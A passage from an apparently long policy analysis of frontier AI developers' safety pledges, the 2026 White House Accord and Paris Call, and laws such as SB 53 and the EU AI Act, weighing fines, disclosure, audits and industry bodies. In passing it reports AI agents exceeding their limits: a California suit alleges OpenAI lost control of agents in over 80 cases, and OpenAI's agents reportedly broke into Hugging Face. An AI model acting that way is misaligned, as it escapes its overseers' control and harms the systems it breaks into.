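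The payoffs may also discourage cooperation less than those in the table do. If the developers fear a disaster, releasing while the other waits might be worth only 2. Each would then prefer to wait as long as it expected the other to wait, and credible reassurance could be enough for both to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI may have been offering that reassurance when they endorsed a conditional pause in June 2026. But a developer that would release anyway can also endorse a pause that it expects never to happen.

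### What the retreat shows about ownership

Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, were publicly traded when the companies weakened their promises, while Anthropic and OpenAI were private. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's commercial business became one in October 2025, six months after the April revision. Neither private ownership nor a public mission was enough to preserve an unconditional pledge to pause. Competition is the obvious shared explanation, since all four develop frontier models and compete for many of the same customers.

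But four companies that all moved in the same direction provide very little evidence about the effect of ownership. If every developer had a 75% chance of weakening its pledge, all four would do so about 32% of the time. If the chance were 90% for listed developers and 60% for private ones, all four would still do so about 29% of the time. The observed result is almost equally likely in both cases, so it cannot rule out a substantial effect of ownership.

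The size of each change might be more informative, but the four developers began with different promises. Anthropic had made an especially detailed commitment to stop, so it had more to withdraw. Meta's definition of critical risk already took other companies' models into account. Mistral had never promised to pause, so it had no such pledge to weaken. Even after Anthropic weakened its commitment, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave its framework the highest grade of the nine they assessed.

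The timing doesn't suggest a simple effect of listing either. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, yet OpenAI added its clause ten months before Anthropic's major revision. Anthropic made that revision about three months before it submitted its draft listing papers, so preparing to list could have influenced the revision, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

Besides competition, the four developers share other pressures, including uncertain tests and slow progress on regulation. California's law could also have encouraged vaguer promises, since it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note. But OpenAI changed its policy before the law took effect, Anthropic handles its legal obligations in a separate document, and such a fine would be tiny for any of these companies.

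Developers also have a reason to emphasize competition, because blaming careless rivals sounds better than admitting that a pause would cost too much. They have given other reasons for some changes. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in the same revision that added the clause about rivals, saying that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm.

Directors with a public mission may be especially persuaded by the argument that pausing alone, while rivals continue, would leave the world in more danger. OpenAI's charter now requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions, which should make it harder to abandon a pause for profit. But the rule doesn't stop a director who believes that argument, even mistakenly, from voting to end a pause for the sake of the mission.

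Control of the four developers also varies less than the split between listed and private companies suggests. At each of them, founders' votes, a nonprofit parent or a trust kept ordinary outside investors from easily replacing the directors. Amazon and Microsoft would be a better comparison because both have published safety frameworks and their shareholders can outvote management, but the index covers neither.

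## Which pledges and laws reach the less-watched firms

If leading developers relax their safeguards when a rival is careless, public safety depends partly on whether anyone can restrain that rival. A pledge doesn't restrain a firm that never signs it, and a little-known firm that signs has less reputation to lose by breaking it. A law can bind both kinds of firm, but only if its definitions cover them.

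### Two pledges from late 2026

President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal safety controls, staff with the power to oversee them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. They had already taken or promised some of these steps, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

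The one-page text contained no deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed to form safety teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, but would only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

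Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The signatories have reasons besides reputation to keep officials happy. The Pentagon buys from most of them, and the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to suspend a model three months earlier. The Accord could make the biggest difference at SpaceX, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

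*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives to the White House lunch but did not sign. Outside shareholders could outvote management at both companies, but also at Nvidia, which did sign. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the text.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six governments and ten companies promised to develop a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. The companies also agreed to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

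The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it was too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the official Canadian version omits it.

The table groups developers by their owners when the companies signed each pledge.

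| Main owners | Signed the Accord | Signed the Paris Call | Signed neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market investors | Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX | Microsoft | Amazon, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax |
| Private investors, with a legal public mission | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI | None of the leading developers |
| Other private owners | None | Mistral, Cohere and five smaller firms | DeepSeek, Reflection |
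| A state | None | None | Technology Innovation Institute |

Most Accord signatories were listed and most Paris signatories were private, but the difference probably comes from who hosted each pledge. The White House gathered large American companies, while President Emmanuel Macron attracted several European start-ups. No Chinese developer signed either pledge.

Consumer protection law gives these pledges some legal force, but only against developers that made them. A company that falsely claims to have kept a pledge may be misleading the public. The penalties can be small. In its suit against OpenAI, California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents. If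 a court counted 53 undisclosed cases as one violation each, the penalties would total $265,000. A court could count violations differently, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct.

### Laws that apply under any owner

Three laws bind developers whether they are publicly traded, private or state-owned. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter rules for models that pose "systemic risk". The descriptions of the New York and EU laws are general background.

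| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 for the systemic-risk rules |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million a year for the main duties | $500 million a year | None |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and serious incidents | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Test models, reduce risks, protect weights and report serious incidents |
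| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). According to PolicyRisk, a large developer must publish any material change to its framework, and the reason for it, within 30 days. This makes it harder to drop a promise quietly, as many companies did with their climate targets. But each developer writes its own framework, so SB 53 does not prevent it from including a clause that makes its commitments depend on what rivals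 do.

Developers can meet the EU's systemic-risk duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do.

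The code could matter most for Mistral, which never published the framework it promised in Seoul. If one of its models passes the EU threshold, the code requires Mistral to write a framework and give it to the Commission. The public may learn less than officials, because much of this information goes directly to regulators under the EU rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts these rules with California's law, which requires developers to post reports on their websites.

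Laws like these can help careful developers keep their promises. In the earlier example, testing cost $50 million if rivals also delayed their models, but $200 million if they did not. A law that requires everyone to test brings the cost back to $50 million. This may be one reason OpenAI, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, asked California to strengthen a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Established developers may also favor rules that small rivals would struggle to afford.

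Federal legislation could replace the state laws. Congress has tried to override state AI rules before, but Duball reports that Congress was at an impasse in September. Trump opposes a federal safety law, so for now the Accord is the main national arrangement in the United States.

### How entrants can fall below the thresholds

The revenue threshold excludes some firms that have already broken a pledge. MiniMax and Z.ai, both publicly listed, failed to publish the frameworks they had promised. California would require a framework only at $500 million in revenue. MiniMax reported about $53 million for the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai about $27 million for the first half of that year.

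SB 53 does place some duties on smaller companies. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report about it, whatever its revenue, but the $1 million fines apply only to large developers. California determines size by revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up whose sales rise from $50 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

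Ownership can affect which firms count as large, because California adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. A developer with $200 million in sales would therefore count as large if it belonged to a big conglomerate. If several venture funds held minority stakes in it and none had control, only its own sales would count, so it could have different duties even if it released the same model.

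Thresholds based on computing power can miss capable models, because developers keep finding ways to train them with fewer operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that had been among the most capable in the world.

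SB 53 can still apply to Anthropic despite Kaplan's disclosure, because the law covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. But developers must publish reports only for models above the threshold, so California law may not have required reports for most of the Claude models released in 2026. If so, the public depended on Anthropic's voluntary commitment to publish them.

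California counts the operations used in the original training and in any later fine-tuning or other major changes toward its threshold. The European Commission's guidelines also count computing power used to generate artificial training data. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations would be below the American thresholds but at five times the European one.

Some models fall below all three. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and its weights later became the basis for the R1 model, which drew worldwide attention. V3 used about 37 billion parameters (individual weights) to process each piece of text. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion pieces. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each piece of text, which gives:

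6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American ones. The Commission can classify a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk, for example because it is unusually capable or has many users, but officials must first notice the model and make a case.

An entrant can also download another developer's open-weight model and fine-tune it, which may take very little computing power. Under California's definition, the entrant is a frontier developer only if it has itself used more than 10^26 operations. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if the changes took more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's safeguards usually takes much less than that.

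### Whether the fines are large enough

Fines can deter a firm that has no reputation to protect, but California's are too low to do so alone. In the earlier example, a developer saved $50 million by skipping a month of tests. A $1 million fine would not change that decision, even if the state were certain to discover the skipped tests. SB 53's effect depends mostly on what customers, investors and officials do with the information it makes public.

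European fines put more pressure on large developers. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, so a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine would cost it $150 million on average, three times what it saved by skipping the tests.

The same law is weaker against a developer with $100 million in revenue, which faces a maximum fine of €15 million (about $17 million). If a month's delay cost the developer a month of sales, or about $8 million, the fine would deter it only if the chance of having to pay was at least about one in two. But the Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which could hurt a small developer more than the fine.

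### Compulsory disclosure and outside audits

Disclosure rules can give an obscure firm a reputation to lose. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene, so customers could judge an unfamiliar place before walking in. The grades' effect on health is disputed. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%, but when the law professor Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019, the fall seemed to be due to a salmonella outbreak that had inflated cases before the grades began.

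For an AI start-up, disclosure mainly raises the chance that outsiders discover a breach. Suppose a start-up worth $60 million can save $10 million by skipping tests. If the chance of discovery is 10%, exposure would have to cost the start-up $100 million to deter it, which is more than the company is worth. If disclosure raises that chance to 50%, a loss of $20 million is enough.

The main objection is that disclosure achieves little if nobody acts on it. Diners understand a C hygiene grade in a restaurant window, but few customers can tell whether a developer's tests for biological dangers are adequate. In Doshi and colleagues' study of toxic releases, listed firms did no better than private ones despite public scrutiny.

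Auditors have expertise that customers lack, but they may be lenient with a company that pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in an experiment with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which already required pollution audits. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

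This evidence is especially relevant because most of the factories had no famous brand to protect. It also suggests that the Accord has a serious weakness, since each company hires its own auditor. Paying auditors from a common fund would give them less reason to please the developers they examine.

Qualified auditors may also be hard to find. A California Assembly committee considered a version of SB 53 that required audits only from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the final law did not require audits. The six Accord companies gave themselves four weeks from their December meeting to hire an auditor.

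### Conditions from buyers, cloud providers and insurers

A company that a developer depends on can demand safeguards without a new law. Visa, Mastercard and other payment networks require shops that accept their cards to follow common data-security rules. Even a corner shop unknown outside its street has to comply or risk fines and losing the ability to take cards. Insurers can have similar power. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company sent inspectors to examine the boilers it covered, because it would have to pay if one exploded.

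This approach makes L large even for a firm the public has never heard of. A start-up that expects $30 million from a bank that insists on independent tests stands to lose that money if it skips them. Cloud providers could go further by refusing to rent computers for a large training run until the developer shows that it can protect the weights. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher on openness than the others, which is somewhat encouraging.

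The main objection is that large customers, cloud providers and insurers may not want stronger safeguards. The Pentagon used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions from Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn money by renting out computing power, own stakes in some developers and compete with others, so they have reasons to favor some customers and be lenient with those that pay the most. Insurers can refuse to cover AI, and in 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

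### An industry standards body

Companies sometimes police one another because an accident at one would hurt them all. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its experts inspect and grade each plant and report the results to the company's chief executive. The grades also affect the plant's insurance premiums. A badly run utility faces pressure from its peers and insurers even if the public never sees its grade.

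The American chemical industry's Responsible Care program was less successful. Companies adopted it after gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than nonmembers. At the time, the program had no outside checks and did not penalize members that broke its rules, so careless companies could join to improve their image.

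A standards body for AI would face the same danger if any developer could join without an inspection. If it imposed strict rules, careless developers could stay out. Nuclear utilities had little choice about joining theirs because they needed a government license and insurance to run a reactor, but no American law requires a license to train an AI model. The Frontier Model Forum could become such a body, but its members are already among the most closely watched developers. Rules that delayed every member's products might also lead to accusations of illegal collusion.

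### Open-weight and foreign developers

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can change or run the model without the developer's permission. The table compares how the four remedies would work for open-weight models and for developers based outside the country that imposes the remedy.

| Remedy | Open-weight models | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure | Covers the original release, but often not modified versions | Works if the developer wants access to the market; fines are hard to collect from a company with no local assets |
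| Outside audit | Must come before release, because nobody can recall the weights | Needs the developer's cooperation or a ban on unaudited models |
| Conditions from buyers, clouds and insurers | Reach businesses that use or host the model, but not people who run it on their own computers | Work when the developer needs foreign customers or computers; weak if it has enough of both at home |
| Standards body | Could set tests for release, but has no power over nonmembers | Needs members from several countries or matching standards abroad |

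The EU excuses developers that publish a model under a free and open-source license from some paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Developers outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there, which gives officials someone to contact but doesn't guarantee that a foreign company will pay a fine.

DeepSeek is a difficult case for all of these arrangements. It is private, Chinese and founder-controlled, it signed neither of the 2026 pledges, and it gives away its model weights. Chinese officials can pressure the company directly. Outside China, the most practical targets are probably the businesses that host or use its models. A European bank, for example, could refuse to use a DeepSeek model without independent safety tests, and its cloud provider could pay for tests whose results all its customers could use. Even without DeepSeek's cooperation, outside testers could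 examine the published weights, which they cannot do with a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic.
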